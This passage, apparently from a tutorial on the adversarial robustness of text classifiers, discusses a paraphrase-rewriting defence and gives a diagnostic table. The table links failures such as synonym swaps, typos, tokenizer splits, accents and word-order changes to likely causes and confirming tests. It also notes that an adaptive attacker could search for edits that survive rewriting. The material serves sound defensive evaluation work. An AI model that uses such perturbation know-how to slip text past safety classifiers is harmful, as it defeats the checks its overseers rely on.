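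The attacks in this test could not adapt to the rewriting, because Jiang and colleagues first produced texts that fooled the classifier alone and then rewrote them. An attacker who queried the whole system could look for edits that survive rewriting, so accuracy would probably be lower against such an attacker. Rewriting the same content in new words corrected many errors, which shows that those errors depended on the exact wording. The test does not show whether a rare word or an odd split caused them, because rewriting removes both.

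### From a failure to its likely cause

People can test most of these explanations on their own classifiers by changing one thing at a time. They should first check that the altered text still has the same correct label.

| Observed failure | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym changes the label | The word is rare, or rarely occurs next to these neighbours | Compare common and rare substitutes for the same word, with equal numbers of each |
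| A typo changes the label in one word but not in others | The classifier relies heavily on that word | Put the same kind of typo in the most influential, least influential and random words |
| Typos in important words often change the label | The tokenizer splits those words into unfamiliar pieces | Keep the text unchanged and give the classifier random splits of it |
| Accented letters change the label | The tokenizer treats them as unrelated to the plain letters | Remove the accents, check that the tokens match the original ones, and classify the text again |
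| A paraphrase with the same content words changes the label | Sensitivity to word order | Put the original words in the new order without replacing any |
| A paraphrase with missing or new content words changes the label | Lost or changed information | Make the same changes to the words without reordering the sentence |
| An inference classifier says "entailment" although the two sentences assign the roles differently | Reliance on word overlap | Swap who does what to whom and keep all the words |
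| Training on one attack helps against all of them | Predictions that change after small shifts, or shorter training | Train a second model equally long on clean text only |
| A defence works on stored adversarial texts but not against a new attack | The defence fits the old texts, or the old attack could not adapt | Run the attack against the whole defended system, averaging repeated queries if its scores are random |
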